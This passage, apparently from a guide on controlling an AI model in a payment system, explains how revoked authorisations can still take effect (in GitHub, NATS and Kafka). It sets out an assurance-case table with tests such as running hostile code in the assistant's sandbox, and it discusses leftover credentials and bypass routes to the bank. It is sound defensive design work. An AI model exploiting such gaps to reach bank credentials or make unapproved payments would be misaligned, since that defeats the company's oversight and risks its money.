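A guarantee about the company's software can also cover too little of the process. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks when a company can truthfully report that work it authorised can no longer cause an effect it would reject. The answer depends on the effect frontier, the last point at which anyone can prevent the effect. If an outside provider carries out the work, that point may be inside the provider's systems, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

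Santos-Grueiro traced six paths through four widely used services. Three of the failures have close parallels in payments.

On GitHub, where developers store and review code, an application approved one version of a proposed change and asked a tool to merge it, but a different version could replace it before the merge. GitHub's own interface lets the caller name the approved version and refuses the merge if the current version doesn't match, but the MCP tool in the study didn't offer that option. Repeated checks don't solve this, because the version can still change after the last one. The company would have the same problem if its bank accepted only the name of a saved payee instead of the approved account number.

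NATS, which passes messages between programs, could report no stored or pending messages while a program that had already received one was still able to act on it. Similarly, an empty queue in the bank's interface might mean only that the payments have moved to the next stage.

Kafka stores streams of records on several servers. Santos-Grueiro withdrew a program's permission to write and waited until every server had applied the change. A request that had passed its permission check earlier still wrote its record afterwards. The first formal model of this system had treated the withdrawal as complete once every server had applied it. The model's reasoning was valid, but it did not extend to the effect frontier, the point at which a request takes effect.

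The repair for Kafka blocks new uses of the withdrawn permission, then waits for earlier requests to finish before reporting that the withdrawal is complete. It worked in a test deployment for one kind of write with a fixed set of servers. A company can't build this into its bank's systems, but it can ask the bank which status means that a transfer can no longer go out. Until it sees that status, it should assume that a cancelled payment may still go out.

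Santos-Grueiro chose the six paths for their variety, so they don't show how common these failures are. The analysis also assumes that no other credential or channel leads to the same effect, and its machine-checked proofs cover only the paths in the model.

### An assurance case for the invoice system

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has a particular property, with evidence for each condition the argument relies on. For the invoice system, the main claim could be that the assistant can't cause a payment unless the payment program has permitted that exact payment. This claim doesn't cover payments that staff make on the bank's website, but the assistant must not be able to use their logins.

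| Claim | Evidence | Test that could refute it | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules say what finance meant | Finance reviews the rules and a set of example invoices | Someone who hasn't read the rules writes new cases, and one gets the wrong result | The examples include the cases that matter |
| The logic never permits an unapproved new account | A proof, or a complete search of a small model that also finds a legitimate payment | Remove the register check and see whether the search finds the bad payment | The register and approval records are true |
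| The code matches the logic | Comparison with the model, exhaustive for small cases and random for larger ones | Any disagreement, or a planted fault that goes unnoticed | The compiler, libraries and database work |
| Every route to the bank goes through the adapter | A list of all logins, scripts, payment files and network routes | A payment on the bank statement has no matching permit | The bank's list of logins is complete |
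| The model can't obtain bank credentials | Only the adapter holds them, and the company has replaced all older ones | Run hostile code in the assistant's sandbox and try to pay €1 | The sandbox holds |
| Forged permits fail | The adapter verifies the signature and every field | Change each field in turn, or sign with the wrong key | The signing key is secret |
| Each permit works once | All copies of the adapter share one record | Present a permit to two adapters at once, and again after a crash | The shared record survives failures |
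| No payment leaves while the policy service is down | The adapter has no fallback that allows payments | Stop the service before, during and after a request | Nobody has an emergency override |
| A withdrawn approval stops any payment not yet sent | The adapter checks the approval just before sending | Withdraw it at each earlier stage | The bank may still complete transfers it has received |
| The evidence applies to the current system | Each result names the versions it covers | Change a component and see whether the old approval still lets it go live | Someone notices changes made by the bank |

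Listing the paths is the hardest part, because a forgotten path won't be in the system's documentation. The company should build the list from several independent sources. The bank can identify every user and key that can start a payment. The company can search its code and scheduled jobs for programs that contact the bank or write payment files, and check its network logs for machines that have connected to the bank. A path that appears in only one source needs an explanation. Son's corrected count also came from examining the running system.

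Matching the bank statement against the permits is a particularly useful check because the company's software doesn't produce the statement. If the statement shows a payment by the month-end script, the mediation claim is false, however good the proofs are. But this check finds only routes that somebody has used, and only after the money has gone, so the company still has to test the unused ones.

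After the company deletes the bank password from the model's instructions, copies may remain in old logs, settings files or the memory of a tool the model can call. The company should issue new credentials to the adapter and cancel the old ones, so that any forgotten copy stops working. If the month-end script then fails because it relied on the old credentials, the company has found another path to the bank that bypassed the adapter.

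Khan ran small versions of several of these tests on SoundGate. The gate refused forged approvals and forged rejections. When Khan killed it mid-run and restarted it from its saved log, it refused to repeat an effect it had already released. When the gate was never started, the tool's effect didn't happen. The company's tests should also confirm that legitimate payments resume after each failure.

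Every change to the rules needs two checks, one for whether legitimate work still succeeds and one for whether a forbidden action has become possible. Of 51 changes that Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, Agenra's checker certified all 21 that kept every legitimate workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. But a change that raised the limit on sent reports from one to two passed this check even though it allowed a forbidden second report. Most checks on individual changes took about a tenth of a second, so a company could run this kind of check before every policy update.

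Other changes affect different rows of the table. The company has to compare the code with the logic again for each new version of the payment program, and recheck where the effect frontier is for each new bank interface. Replacing the model doesn't invalidate the proof about the payment rules, because the proof doesn't rely on the model's behaviour. But a new model often comes with new tools, and the company has to check whether any of them opens another route to the bank.
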